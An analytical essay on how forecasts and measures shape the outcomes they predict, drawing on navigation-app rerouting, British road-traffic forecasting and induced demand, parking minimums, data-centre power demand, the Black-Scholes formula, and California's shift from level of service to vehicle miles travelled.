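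The gains are small, but they come from rerouting very few trips. They show that the usual recommendations left traffic short of the best overall arrangement, as Wardrop's principles imply. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, a 2016 simulation study, Çolak, Lima and González had already found that a central routing scheme can save significant time even if drivers give only moderate weight to the common good.

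The experiment did not compare a city with navigation apps to one without them. People looked for fast routes long before these apps existed, so some of the waste that Google reduced would exist anyway. Estimates of the environmental benefit vary. Arora and Kreidieh describe potential savings of thousands of tons of carbon dioxide per city per year, while SFGate reports about 1,000 metric tons per year, equal to the emissions of about 200 vehicles.

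Frequent switching hides slow effects here, as it did in the Los Angeles policing trial. If driving became permanently easier, people might make more trips and fill the roads again. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author of the study, told SFGate that "you cannot be too successful" for this reason, and that the researchers had deliberately made only marginal changes. People were unlikely to start driving because of a one-day route change, so the experiment could not measure how much of the gain would last. Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed city authorities or the drivers it rerouted.

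### Traffic on side streets

Average speed doesn't measure the effects on people who live along the new routes. In 2017 navigation apps repeatedly sent drivers through Leonia, a small New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge, and the town responded by closing most of its streets to non-residents at rush hour. Planetizen (2018) reported a warning from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, that such apps could help an individual driver while making congestion worse overall.

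In cases like Leonia, it is hard to tell how much of the traffic the apps caused, since some drivers would have left a jammed highway anyway. An error in Scotland gives clearer evidence, because the app diverted drivers from a road that was open throughout. In September 2026, Google Maps showed the A9, a major road, as closed and directed drivers onto a single-track country road. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that traffic blocked three Perthshire villages for a whole weekend and that some residents could not leave home. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) also attributes the days of disruption to the software.

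Navigation apps can move cars towards main roads, as in the Italian simulations, and also into side streets. A main road is normally the quickest choice, so widespread use of an app concentrates traffic there. When the main road suddenly jams, the side streets become quicker and a live app sends drivers into them. The simulated apps used typical conditions, so they could not reproduce this second effect, but Cornacchia and colleagues cite studies in which navigation moved traffic from highways to local streets and parks.

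France regulates these recommendations through a decree of August 2022 and the climate law behind it. Digital travel services must inform users about the environmental impact of their journeys, and they may not exclusively favour secondary roads unsuited to heavy through traffic. The word "exclusively" weakens the restriction, since an app that lists a motorway alongside a shortcut appears to comply even if most drivers choose the shortcut. No published evaluation seems to have measured whether French side streets became quieter. A stricter rule would be technically feasible, because in Google's experiment engineers made the algorithm avoid chosen segments and look for alternatives on similar types of road.

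### What could turn inefficiency into lock-in

Route predictions change behaviour, and the changed traffic feeds the next prediction. But the resulting traffic pattern does not seem hard to leave. In the car-share example, more driving led to more roads and then to still more driving. Congestion has the opposite effect, because each extra car makes a road less attractive to the next driver. The economist Martin Beckmann and colleagues proved in 1956 that if every road gets slower as its own traffic grows, only one set of traffic levels satisfies Wardrop's first principle. As long as the roads and the number of trips stay the same, those levels do not depend on which routes the apps recommended first.

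In the Braess town, an app that predicts 80-minute journeys will be right every day, so its forecasts confirm a bad state. No driver can improve matters alone, but the council could return journeys to 65 minutes by closing the link. This situation comes from the road layout and would be the same whatever the town's history. In Google's experiment, a change that lasted only a day or so had a measurable effect, which suggests that ordinary traffic adapts quickly. Navigation is therefore a better example of collective inefficiency than of performative lock-in.

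That conclusion assumes that the apps have accurate travel times for the routes they don't recommend, but historical data could be out of date. Suppose the main road takes 20 minutes and a back road takes 18, but the app estimates 25 for the back road from data collected during roadworks. The app recommends the main road, its forecast of 20 minutes proves correct, and few users drive the back road, so the app gets little data to correct its estimate. If the estimate had instead been 15 minutes, the app would have sent drivers down the back road, and their trips would have revealed the true time. Overestimates of travel time can therefore last longer than underestimates.

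Local drivers who ignore the recommendation weaken this effect if their phones report their speed. Discarding old information also weakens it. Google Maps normally removes a user's report of a crash or an obstruction if nobody confirms it, but *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026) describes a glitch that left such reports active for hours or days. A false closure is a bigger problem than a false crash report, because an app that diverts its users away from a road also loses the phone data that would show cars moving along it. It is unclear whether this delayed the correction in Scotland.

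Construction could have a more lasting effect. Trafficure's *How Pune Turned Traffic Data Into a City-Wide Decongestion Plan*, a software vendor's case study, describes how police in the Indian city of Pune used Google Maps data on 964 roads to rank the worst junctions, then gave the city's engineers a plan for permanent changes that prioritised 22 of them. The vendor reports that average speeds rose from 20 to 26.8 kilometres an hour. If some of those junctions were busy because apps sent drivers there, rebuilding them would make the recommended routes faster and attract more recommendations, and the new road layout would make that pattern harder to reverse. The case study does not show that this happened in Pune, where the junctions may have been bottlenecks before anyone used an app.

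Nobody appears to have measured either kind of lock-in. Cornacchia and colleagues did not update each service's typical travel times to reflect the simulated traffic. They expect that updating them would make the concentration worse, but leave this for future research.

Researchers could test the historical records fairly easily by driving routes that an app seldom recommends and comparing their times with its forecasts. If the app overestimated times on those routes but was accurate on popular ones, missing data would be a likely cause. There may be many routes worth trying, since *A computational framework for quantifying route diversification in road networks* (2025) cites an estimate that 16 per cent of highway-based routes have a quicker alternative. Measuring the effect of rebuilt junctions would take years and require records of which drivers had followed an app's advice before the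 rebuilding. The apps' providers are the most likely to have these records. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) note that platforms routinely run internal experiments on their recommendations but restrict outside researchers' access to the results.

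## Demand forecasts that are turned into roads, parking and power stations

A motorway built because of a bad traffic forecast stays for decades, whereas a navigation app can replace a bad forecast within minutes. British road planners long predicted how much traffic would grow and then provided enough road to carry it, an approach that critics came to call "predict and provide".

### How predict and provide worked

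The process began with a national forecast based on assumptions about factors such as incomes, fuel prices and population. To plan a particular road, planners then measured existing traffic through counts and roadside interviews, and multiplied it by growth factors. According to a minister's written answer in Hansard (1994), they had to keep these growth factors in line with the national forecast. Local people who thought the forecast too high could not contest it at the public inquiry. According to Goodwin's *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits* (2026), a report for the Department for Transport, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had ruled this out in 1980, in effect because the forecasts were government policy.

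Planners next compared journey times with and without the new road. In the 1980s and early 1990s they normally assumed that the same number of vehicles would travel either way. But a faster road attracts extra traffic, known as induced demand, because people drive further, make more trips or switch from the bus to the car. Traffic grew after the road opened, and planners based their next forecast partly on the new counts.

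Officials had known about induced demand for decades. When the Great West Road opened in London in 1925, it carried four and a half times as many vehicles as the old route had, yet traffic on the old route did not fall. A Ministry of Transport manual of 1968 estimated that induced traffic on large schemes would add between 5 and 25 per cent to the normal forecast. Goodwin has been unable to discover exactly when or why the ministry stopped counting induced traffic in the late 1970s. Suggested reasons are that assuming a fixed number of trips simplified the modelling, or that it strengthened the case for roads that officials thought essential.

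Leaving even a little extra traffic out of a forecast can greatly overstate a road's benefit. Suppose 10,000 drivers use a congested route each day, and a wider road would save each of them five minutes, or 50,000 minutes in total. If the road attracts another 1,000 drivers, the added congestion might cut the saving to three minutes each, or 30,000 minutes for the original drivers. Planners credit the new drivers with half of the three minutes on average, since some would have come for almost any saving and others would not have come for less than three minutes. That adds 1,500 minutes, bringing the total to 31,500, which is 37 per cent less than the saving forecast without the extra traffic.

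In 1994 SACTRA, a government advisory committee that included Goodwin, concluded that induced traffic was real and that appraisals should include it. Travelwest (2020), a transport information service for the Bristol area, reports the committee's finding that traffic on 151 improved roads averaged 10.4 per cent above forecasts that left out induced traffic, and that traffic on 85 alternative routes was 16.4 per cent higher than forecast.

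The department objected that its national forecast of 1984 had been too low, so traffic would have exceeded the forecast on any road. That was a fair criticism of those figures, since the department had forecast 29 per cent growth between 1982 and 1995 and traffic grew by 51 per cent. But the committee also drew on travel surveys, economic studies and computer models, which supported the same conclusion.

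### Highways and traffic in 228 American cities

Cities with more roads usually have more traffic, but that does not show which caused which, because governments may build highways in growing cities or use them to prop up declining ones. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, tried to isolate the effect of roads on traffic, using data on interstate highways in 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. They estimated an elasticity, the percentage by which driving on interstates rises when the total length of interstate lanes rises by 1 per cent.

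| Method | What it compares | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | Cities with more and less highway, allowing for population and geography | 0.86 |
| First differences | Changes within each city over a decade | 1.00 |
| Instrumental variables | Differences in highway length that old maps predict | 1.03 |

The third method uses the routes of expeditions between 1835 and 1850, the railways of 1898 and a highway plan of 1947. All three help predict where today's interstates run, because road builders followed old trails and railway lines and built much of the plan. But an explorer in 1840 could not have chosen a route based on how much people would drive there 150 years later. If cities with more of these old routes, railways and planned highways have more traffic than others of similar size and geography, the interstates are the likely cause.

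The 1947 plan is the map most open to doubt, since its designers might have anticipated which cities would grow. Duranton and Turner answer that population growth around 1947 was unrelated to the length of highway planned. The three maps give different elasticities when used separately: 1.10 for the 1947 plan, 1.03 for the railways and 0.75 for the expeditions, all with wide margins of error.

With an elasticity of 1, a city that adds 10 per cent to its lanes gets 10 per cent more traffic, and each lane ends up as busy as before. Duranton and Turner estimated that commercial vehicles accounted for 19 to 29 per cent of the extra traffic, households driving more for 9 to 39 per cent, and migration to the city for 5 to 21 per cent. At most 10 per cent came from other roads.

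The loop also requires traffic to lead to more roads, and the American evidence for this is much weaker. Duranton and Turner concluded that governments assigned highways to cities "with little or no regard for the prevailing level of traffic". If anything, cities with less demand for travel got more highways. In one of their checks, traffic grew slightly faster between 1983 and 1993 in cities that gained lanes in the following decade. Governments may have responded late to the growth, or cities that add lanes in one decade may just tend to do so in the next. A comparison between cities also cannot show whether Congress paid for more highways overall because traffic was rising.

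New lanes explain only a small part of the growth in American driving. In the average metropolitan area, interstate lanes increased by 12 per cent over the twenty years and traffic by 105 per cent. At an elasticity of 1.03, the added lanes would account for about 13 of those 105 percentage points. This gives some support to *Induced Travel Demand Induces Media Attention* (Polzin, 2023), which accepts the theory of induced demand but attributes most new demand on expanded roads to causes such as population growth. Polzin also calls it misleading to suggest that induced demand will fully absorb new capacity, but Duranton and Turner's estimate suggests otherwise, at least for interstates in cities.

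Later work has not produced one agreed figure. Hsu and Zhang (2014) estimated 1.24 to 1.34 for Japan's national expressways. RAND Europe's *A review of induced travel demand*, commissioned by the British government, warned that most of the evidence came from large metropolitan areas outside the UK.

The dispute has practical consequences in California, where the state transport department, Caltrans, must estimate the induced traffic from every highway expansion. It uses a calculator that assumes an elasticity of 1.0 for interstates and 0.75 for other major highways. *Induced Travel Estimation Revisited* (Manville, 2024), a report for UCLA ITS, describes the controversy over applying such averages to single projects. For 20 new lane miles in the Riverside–San Bernardino area, the calculator gives 100.9 million extra vehicle miles a year. That is about 13,800 vehicles a day on every new lane,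 all of them new traffic for the region, and the estimate is the same wherever in the region the lane is built. An average that is right across whole cities can still be badly wrong for a particular bridge or a quiet stretch at the edge of town. Caltrans plans new research on bottlenecks such as bridges and tunnels.

### Free parking by law

Parking is a clear example of a forecast that produces its own evidence. Donald Shoup, an American planning scholar, described how this happens in *The High Cost of Free Parking* (2005). Surveyors counted parked cars at the busiest hour, mostly at suburban sites where parking was free and public transport scarce. The Institute of Transportation Engineers published the results as rates of "parking generation" for each kind of building. Cities turned such rates into legal minimums, so anyone who built a shop or a block of flats had to provide enough spaces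 to meet the peak demand for free parking.

With that many spaces, owners had little reason to charge for them. The car parks also pushed buildings apart, which made walking harder. The next surveyor therefore found more suburban sites with free parking and plenty of cars. Half of the 101 rates in the institute's 1987 manual came from four or fewer surveys, and about a fifth came from only one. But more surveys of free car parks would not have shown how many spaces people would want if they had to pay.

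The loop depends on parking causing people to own cars, and San Francisco's housing lotteries provide unusually good evidence that it does. Lottery winners get an affordable flat in whichever building has one available, so they have little chance to choose a building for its garage. Millard-Ball and colleagues (2021) found that the rate of car ownership was more than twice as high in buildings with at least one parking space per home as in buildings with none.

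Developers built less parking when cities relaxed their minimums, which shows how much of the supply had depended on the law. After London replaced minimums with maximums in 2004, new housing had about 40 per cent less parking, and Guo and Ren (2013) attributed nearly all of the fall to the end of the minimums. After Seattle reduced or removed its requirements, developers of 868 residential projects built 40 per cent fewer spaces than the old rules would have required (Gabbe, Pierce and Clowers, 2020).

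Results were more mixed in Buffalo, New York, which abolished all its parking minimums in 2017. Hess and Rehler (2021) found that mixed-use developments then provided 53 per cent fewer spaces than the old code required, but single-use projects on average provided more than it required. Habit or real demand can evidently keep parking plentiful without a law. Repeal also affects only new buildings, so existing car parks remain until someone finds it worthwhile to build on them. These studies measured parking spaces, so they do not show how much less people drove.

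### Forecasts that were too high

British road traffic has grown much more slowly than forecast, so the forecasts have not simply fulfilled themselves. Goodwin compares the national forecasts with provisional figures for 2025, and the annual rates below follow from his totals.

| Forecast made in | Period | Central forecast | Actual growth | Forecast per year | Actual per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
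| 1989 | 1988–2025 | 112% | 44% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| 1997 | 1996–2025 | 52% | 22% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 2008 | 2003–2025 | 32% | 11% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 2011 | 2010–2025 | 28% | 9% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 2015 | 2015–2025 | 23% | 9% | 2.1% | 0.9% |

All these forecasts except the last were clearly too high before the pandemic, so Covid does not explain the pattern. The lowest figure in the department's 2015 forecast, 10 per cent, was almost right. Forecasters lowered the expected level of traffic, but each time they expected traffic to start growing quickly again. The central forecast from 2015 implied the same annual growth as the one from 1989.

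Part of the error came from the Treasury's overoptimistic forecasts of economic growth, and part came from each generation of young people since the early 1990s driving less than the one before. The government also cut back the large road programme it had announced alongside the 1989 forecast, and if roads induce traffic, that cut would have held traffic down. So the forecasts were not self-fulfilling in Merton's sense, and traffic visibly fell short of them.

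The forecasts still led to roads, such as the A5–M1 link, a bypass north of Dunstable in Bedfordshire. Mobility Matters' *Computer Says Yes* reports that the government agency National Highways evaluated the link after five years and found smaller changes in traffic than the appraisal had assumed. On the M1 between junctions 28 and 31, the agency forecast "high" value for money from opening the hard shoulder to traffic, then reduced this to "low" because journeys had not become faster. It attributed the slower growth in traffic there to the pandemic. Both corrections came too late to recover the public's money or undo the construction.

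The excessive forecasts also hid the traffic that the roads induced. From about 2002, National Highways looked for induced traffic by comparing the traffic on each finished road with the original forecast, and its published summaries reported that most schemes showed no sign of it. Suppose a road carries 10,000 vehicles a day, and planners forecast that it will carry 14,000 after widening. Traffic on similar roads nearby grows by 10 per cent, and the widened road carries 12,200. An evaluator who compares this with the forecast finds a shortfall of 1,800 and reports no sign of induced traffic. But if the road had grown at the same rate as the similar roads, it would carry only 11,000, so it has 1,200 extra vehicles.

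This is the same error the department pointed out to SACTRA in 1994, but in the opposite direction. Goodwin notes that officials proposed a correction when low forecasts made induced traffic look large, but not when high forecasts made it look small. In 2017, Sloman, Hopkinson and Taylor compared widened roads with unimproved ones and found induced traffic at about SACTRA's level or higher. National Highways adopted a similar method in 2024, but nearly all the evaluations it published in February 2026 still used the old one. Goodwin recommends recalculating the whole series. Until someone does, Britain has no reliable official estimate of how much traffic its road schemes of the past two decades created.

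Road building is also more reversible than the loop suggests. Goodwin's slides for the International Transport Forum summarise cases where authorities took road space away from cars. Traffic fell by 21.9 per cent on average, but the median fall was 10.6 per cent because a few large reductions, such as those from pedestrian schemes in big town centres, raised the average. If drivers respond to losing road space as well as gaining it, a city can undo some induced demand, though it has to give up road space it has already paid for.

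### Decide and provide

British planners now favour an alternative called "decide and provide", or vision-led planning. They first agree what sort of place they want, then work out which transport would bring it about and test the plan against several possible futures. For a new housing estate, the older method was to estimate how many cars would leave in the busiest hour and enlarge the junctions to suit. A vision-led plan might include a target for the share of trips made by car, a bus service and cycle routes funded before residents move in, and larger junctions only if the target is missed.

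This method makes the forecast's influence open and deliberate, but a developer can promise few car trips to avoid paying for a junction, and residents may drive anyway because the expected bus service never starts. The method therefore depends on someone checking the outcome and having the power and money to respond.

Vision-led planning is official policy in England. On 17 August 2026 the government published a new National Planning Policy Framework, which guides councils' decisions on development (UK government, *Creating a clear, rules-based planning system*, 2026). CIHT, the professional institution for highways and transport, welcomed it as a significant step forward. Slater and Carr, transport planners at the consultancy Pegasus Group, found its vision-led principles still "open to interpretation".

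This vagueness was the main complaint about the December 2025 draft. The Transport Planning Society predicted that people would exploit the ambiguity and that the results might "not meaningfully reduce car dependence". It also warned that the draft might change the language of policy without reforming the system that delivers it, as reported in Highways News' *Government must turn vision-led transport policy into a deliverable planning system*.

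Road appraisal supports that worry. The Department for Transport provides alternative futures for testing projects, including "behavioural change", in which the economy grows as expected but people drive less. In the department's illustrative table, that future produces one of the two lowest benefit-cost ratios. Goodwin knows of no road project submitted since then that has used it. Planners can adopt the new vocabulary and still justify a road with the old expectation of traffic growth.

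### Power stations for data centres

American electricity companies are now making the same kind of commitment based on forecasts of demand from data centres. In August 2025 Louisiana's regulator let the utility Entergy build three gas-fired power stations with a combined capacity of about 2,260 megawatts, mainly to supply one Meta data centre. In December 2025 Georgia's regulator approved nearly 10,000 megawatts of new capacity for Georgia Power, most of it for data centres. Construction will cost at least $16.3 billion, and the regulator's staff estimated that customers would pay $50 billion to $60 billion over the following decades, including interest and the company's profit.

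The Louisiana case involved a named customer, but many forecasts count projects that may never be built. A developer planning one data centre can ask several utilities for a connection and accept the first good offer. If a 500-megawatt project applies to four utilities, each accurately records a request for 500 megawatts, and the region appears to need 2,000, four times what the project would use. Utilities also have little reason to be sceptical, because regulated companies earn a return on what they build. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, lists this profit model among the factors that complicate weeding out speculative projects.

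Requiring a financial commitment can greatly shrink a queue, as it did in Ohio. In July 2025 the state's regulator required new large data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power capacity they request, whether they use it or not, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000. Some of that drop may have come from serious projects that the rule drove to other states, rather than from duplicate or speculative requests.

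A demand forecast can raise customers' bills before anyone builds anything. PJM, which runs the grid in Ohio and all or part of twelve other states, buys generating capacity in advance, based on its demand forecast. Its independent market monitor calculated that data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of the 2025–26 capacity auction. The figure includes both existing and expected data centres, so it does not isolate the effect of the forecast. Critics in Canary Media's *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills* argue that projections for Ohio depend on ambitious plans and push bills up.

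Whether other customers gain or lose depends on how many units of electricity the fixed costs are spread over. For example, a utility with annual costs of $100 million and annual sales of a billion units charges 10 cents a unit. If it spends another $30 million a year to serve data centres, the average price falls to 8.7 cents when they buy half a billion units a year, but rises to 13 cents if they never open.

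Customers could pay the higher price even when the demand arrives. In an opinion piece, *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, energy consultant Burgess (2026) accuses some utilities of setting rates by combining their new costs with old, lower sales figures. In the example, that would mean charging 13 cents when the true average cost was 8.7 cents.

Actual effects are probably smaller than in this example. Roberts (2026), in *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*, interviewed two analysts from the consultancy Brattle, who estimate that a large new customer can cut other customers' rates by up to 6 per cent or raise them by up to 9 per cent. Regulators control most of the factors that determine whether rates fall or rise. They can set minimum bills, as Ohio did, or require data centres to bring their own power supply.

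Congress may also require better forecasts. The House passed a bill to do so in September 2026, with support from both parties. EPSA, which represents competitive power producers, welcomed the bill in *Better Load Forecasting Essential to Meeting Data Center Demand, Protecting Ratepayers* (2026). Those producers have their own interest in how much capacity regulated utilities build.

It is too early to tell whether these forecasts will fulfil themselves as parking minimums did. Developers look for places where they can get power quickly, so a utility that overestimates demand and builds for it may attract enough customers to make its forecast appear accurate. But drivers fill a new road partly because they pay nothing extra to use it, whereas data centres have to pay for their electricity, and high prices or strict contracts could lead developers to build elsewhere. To separate the two effects,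 researchers would need to compare where data centres open with where utilities had built ahead of demand.

If the customers don't come, or don't stay, someone will still have to pay for the power stations. Meta's contract in Louisiana lasts 15 years, but a gas-fired power station normally runs for 30 or more. Unless Meta renews or another large customer takes its place, Entergy's other customers could have to pay for the power stations after the contract ends.

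## Measures that define what counts as success

Traffic counts eventually showed that Britain's road forecasts were too high, which was possible because people other than the forecasters could count the traffic. But counting cannot correct every error, because an organisation that judges its work only by what it has chosen to measure may have no score for a better alternative, and more data of the same kind will not provide one.

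Suppose a city grades a junction by the average delay to vehicles. In the busiest hour, 1,000 drivers and 1,500 pedestrians pass through. Widening the road would save each driver 10 seconds but make each pedestrian wait 15 seconds longer. Drivers would gain 10,000 seconds and pedestrians would lose 22,500, yet the junction's grade would improve. Measuring vehicle delay more precisely with better sensors would not change the decision. The cancer centre lacked survival figures for patients it had stopped treating, but another hospital might have had them. In this city, nobody would have a reason to collect figures on pedestrian delay until the city decided that pedestrians' time matters.

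### A formula that moved prices

Sometimes the measure comes from a predictive model. The best-known example is the formula that the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973 for what a call option should cost. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price on or before a set date. Robert C. Merton derived the formula more rigorously. In theory, a trader could copy an option's payoff by buying shares with borrowed money and continuously adjusting the amount as the share price moved. The option should then cost the same as the copy, since otherwise traders could make a riskless profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one.

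For a share that pays no dividend, the price of a call option is

C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

S is the share price, K the strike price, T the time left in years and r the interest rate. N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below d. The remaining input, σ, is the share's volatility, or how much its price fluctuates, and is the only one traders can't look up. With interest at zero, a six-month option to buy a $100 share for $100 should cost $5.64 if volatility is 20 per cent a year and $7.04 if it is 25 per cent. A trader who sees the option selling for $7.04 can work backwards to an "implied volatility" of 25 per cent.

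Implied volatility let traders compare dozens of options on one scale. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* describes how traders began to talk about buying and selling volatility rather than options. Implied volatility also provided a test of the formula. Volatility is a property of the share, so all options on that share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices.

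Option prices did not fit the formula at first. The trader Mathew Gladstein recalled that when the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973, call options sold for 30 to 40 per cent more than the formula's prices. He phoned Scholes to complain that the model was "a joke". Scholes convinced him it was right, and Gladstein asked his firm for more money so he could sell the overpriced options. Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices, with instructions for finding two options on the same share whose implied volatilities differed. Traders bought the cheaper option and sold the more expensive one, which pushed the two implied volatilities closer together.

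The formula also affected the rules of the market in a way that helped make one of its own assumptions true. It assumes that traders can borrow freely, which American regulations prevented. According to *An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003), options dealers gained permission to finance their hedges entirely with borrowed money, as long as the hedges stayed close to the ratio the theory prescribed.

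MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, uses the term "Barnesian" performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, for cases in which people's use of a model makes the world more like the model's description. In counterperformativity, their use of the model makes the world less like it. MacKenzie thinks some formulas could not have become true through use. If an algebra mistake had doubled every price a formula gave, traders who relied on it would have kept losing money, and others would have profited from the error.

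Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, warns that the bar for calling economics performative may be too low. People make markets, so in a weak sense they "perform" every market. The more interesting claim is that option prices moved towards the Black-Scholes formula because traders used it. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory*, argue that this happened, but MacKenzie and Bamford concede that it is uncertain why prices fell. The exchange opened at almost the same time as the formula appeared, and competition between professional traders could have lowered prices anyway. The evidence on implied volatility is stronger, because Black told traders to exploit the same differences that the test measured, and competition alone gives no particular reason for those differences to disappear.

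### When using a model makes it less accurate

Rubinstein (1994), in *Implied Binomial Trees*, measured how well the formula fitted. He took pairs of options that differed only in strike price, found the single volatility that best fitted both, and recorded the remaining percentage error. For options on the shares of 30 companies in 1976–78, the error was about 2 per cent. He later compared options on the S&P 500 share index with strike prices about 9 per cent below and above the index.

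| Year | Median error |
|---|---|
| 1986 | 0.7% |
| 1987 | 1.6% |
| 1988 | 7.0% |
| 1990 | 11.2% |
| 1992 | 15.3% |

The option-pricing formula fitted market prices well before the stock market crash of 19 October 1987 and badly after it. In the years before the crash, many institutions had bought "portfolio insurance", a service that protected them against falling prices by using the theory's method for copying a put option (a right to sell). The method requires an investor to sell more as the price falls. One fund can do this without much effect on the market, but when many do it together, their sales lower the price and they all have to sell again. On the day of the crash, the S&P 500 fell 20 per cent, and the futures contract that portfolio insurers used most fell 29 per cent. Under the formula's assumption about how prices move, the probability of the fall in the futures contract was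 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

MacKenzie and Bamford call the crash counterperformative to the extent that portfolio insurance deepened it, but they say that extent is hard to know. The change in option prices is clearer. Investors became willing to pay much more for protection against large falls, which Rubinstein called "crash-o-phobia". Implied volatilities on the index ranged from about 17 to 18.5 per cent in 1986 and from 12.5 to 19 per cent by 1992.

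MacKenzie argues that if the formula had simply been correct and traders had taken a few years to learn it, the fit would not have worsened after 1987. This is a good argument against the claim that the formula was right all along, though traders may also have learned from the crash that extreme falls are more likely than the formula assumes. MacKenzie cites research suggesting that such learning explains only part of the change.

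The formula's hold on prices weakened within a year or so of the crash, so it was not lock-in. Traders kept implied volatility as a measure, and it revealed the formula's failure. They also had their profits and losses, which the formula did not define.

Other models failed because people optimized for the measure itself. Before the banking crisis of 2007–08, credit-rating agencies let banks download their software for rating packages of loans. Banks could then search for the highest-return packages that would still earn a high rating, which in practice meant the riskiest ones. MacKenzie and Bamford report that default rates on securities backed by subprime mortgages were around a hundred times those assumed in a 2006 Standard & Poor's model. They consider the assumptions defensible on the evidence available in 2006, and argue that gaming the model helped make them false.

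Counterperformativity can also be deliberate. The clearing house that guarantees exchange-traded options in the United States adopted models in which extreme price movements are common, to make such movements less likely.

### A wider road as an environmental remedy

Traffic engineers use "level of service" to grade roads from A to F, usually by vehicle delay. For nearly 50 years, it was the main measure of a project's effect on transport under the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970. The act did not require this measure, but agencies adopted it as their standard method, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Evolving Use of Level of Service Metrics in Transportation Analysis*.

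Suppose one developer plans 100 flats near a city centre and another plans 100 houses at the edge of town. Residents of the flats would drive a total of 1,000 miles a day, and residents of the houses would drive 4,000. The flats add cars to a congested junction, so its traffic grade drops and the city records a significant environmental impact. The developer might have to pay for a wider road, perhaps with a narrower pavement beside it. The houses add four times as much driving but pass, because the driving is on emptier roads where no grade drops. Planners also presumed that new bus and cycle projects would slow cars, which counted as an environmental harm. A wider road counted as a remedy, even though it would attract more traffic.

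In 2013 California passed Senate Bill 743, which removed vehicle delay from environmental review. State officials replaced it with vehicle miles travelled, the total distance that people drive because of a project. Under this measure, the houses in the example would have the larger impact. Local governments had to start using the new measure by July 2020.

Most cities and counties also kept the old measure, level of service. Barbour, Volker and Kaeppelin (2024), in *Can We Align VMT and LOS Analysis and Mitigation?*, surveyed planning directors and received replies from 94 of the state's roughly 540 cities and counties. Of these, 83 per cent still required developers to analyse level of service, now under local rules instead of the environmental act. About 79 per cent had not relaxed their standards for vehicle delay. Two-thirds said developers paid more for the two measures together than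 they had for level of service alone, although most of that group called the increase slight.

The law did change which projects face environmental requirements. Under the new measure, 42 per cent of respondents expected fewer projects to have a significant transport impact and 43 per cent expected more. Those who expected more tended to be in less dense places with fewer public transport commuters. The law's supporters wanted this shift from penalising flats in busy districts to penalising houses that require long drives. But the survey recorded only planners' judgments and did not measure whether people drove less or developers built in different places.

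An earlier survey suggested that cities would abandon level of service more readily. Streetsblog's *California Planners Have Already Been Swapping VMT for LOS* (2019) reports that by 2018 about 40 per cent of jurisdictions had stopped using it even outside environmental review. Some may have gone back to it, or the two surveys may have covered different places or asked about different uses.

One reason level of service survived is that cities had written it into other rules. The legal article *California Modernizes Transportation Impacts Analysis Under CEQA* reports that most local general plans contained level-of-service standards and that some cities used them to set developer fees. In some places voters had approved the standards, so the measure may have lasted partly because residents dislike traffic jams, and not only because it was difficult to remove.

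### Whether alternatives become illegible

The imagined traffic Governor has no category for walkability, so Burr and colleagues call walkability "illegible" to it. They expect the lock-in to deepen until the city has rebuilt its streets to suit the system's targets and other ideas about travel have become "unthinkable".

California supports part of this account. Level of service shaped streets and rules, and many cities kept it after the state dropped it. But buses and bicycles were in some sense legible under the old measure, which scored them badly because they slowed cars. People could also still conceive of alternatives. In Streetsblog's *The Beginning of the End for Level of Service* (2013), Michael James, a project manager at Seattle's transport department, which was still using the grade, described it as "more of a measure of driver convenience than anything else".

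Burr and colleagues also say that a city would struggle to escape a Governor without outside intervention, and California fits their account well. The change came from the legislature, which had passed a law in 2006 to cut greenhouse gas emissions and had come to see delay grades as working against that goal. Officials also had a replacement measure, vehicle miles travelled, which California already used to analyse air quality. Critics of a Governor might have neither a legislature's support nor a replacement measure. If the Governor controlled all the city's traffic sensors, others might lack the data to propose one.

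### Would a richer measure help?

Burr and colleagues accept that richer, evolving measures could turn lock-in into good steering. Engineers have developed versions of level of service that also grade conditions for pedestrians, cyclists and bus passengers. A city that adopted one would at least record the 22,500 seconds that pedestrians lose at the widened junction, which would make the trade-off visible. It would still have to decide how much those seconds matter, because no sensor can measure that. It would reject the wider road if it valued everyone's time equally, but build it if it valued a pedestrian's second at less than 0.44 of a driver's.

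Most of the Californian cities and counties surveyed by Barbour and colleagues now in effect use a richer measure, because they assess both delay and distance driven. About 60 per cent of respondents reported no conflict between the two when reviewing projects. Better walking and cycling routes, relaxed parking requirements, and homes built near shops and jobs can reduce both. The two conflict when a city wants to relieve congestion by adding lanes, because new lanes often induce more driving.

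The new measure, vehicle miles travelled, also has gaps. The U.S. Department of Transportation points out that it does not show how well people can reach their destinations. A new bus route that lets someone without a car get to a hospital does not reduce the total distance driven, so the measure does not capture the benefit. Yet the figure improves when a driver gives up visiting a relative because the journey has become too difficult.

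Every organisation needs some measure, and any measure leaves something out, so an omission alone is not enough for lock-in. If officials assessed projects without a fixed standard, developers would not know what to build and residents would find it hard to challenge a decision. Vehicle delay is also a real problem, and not only for drivers. James explained that Seattle still graded junctions mainly to keep its buses moving.

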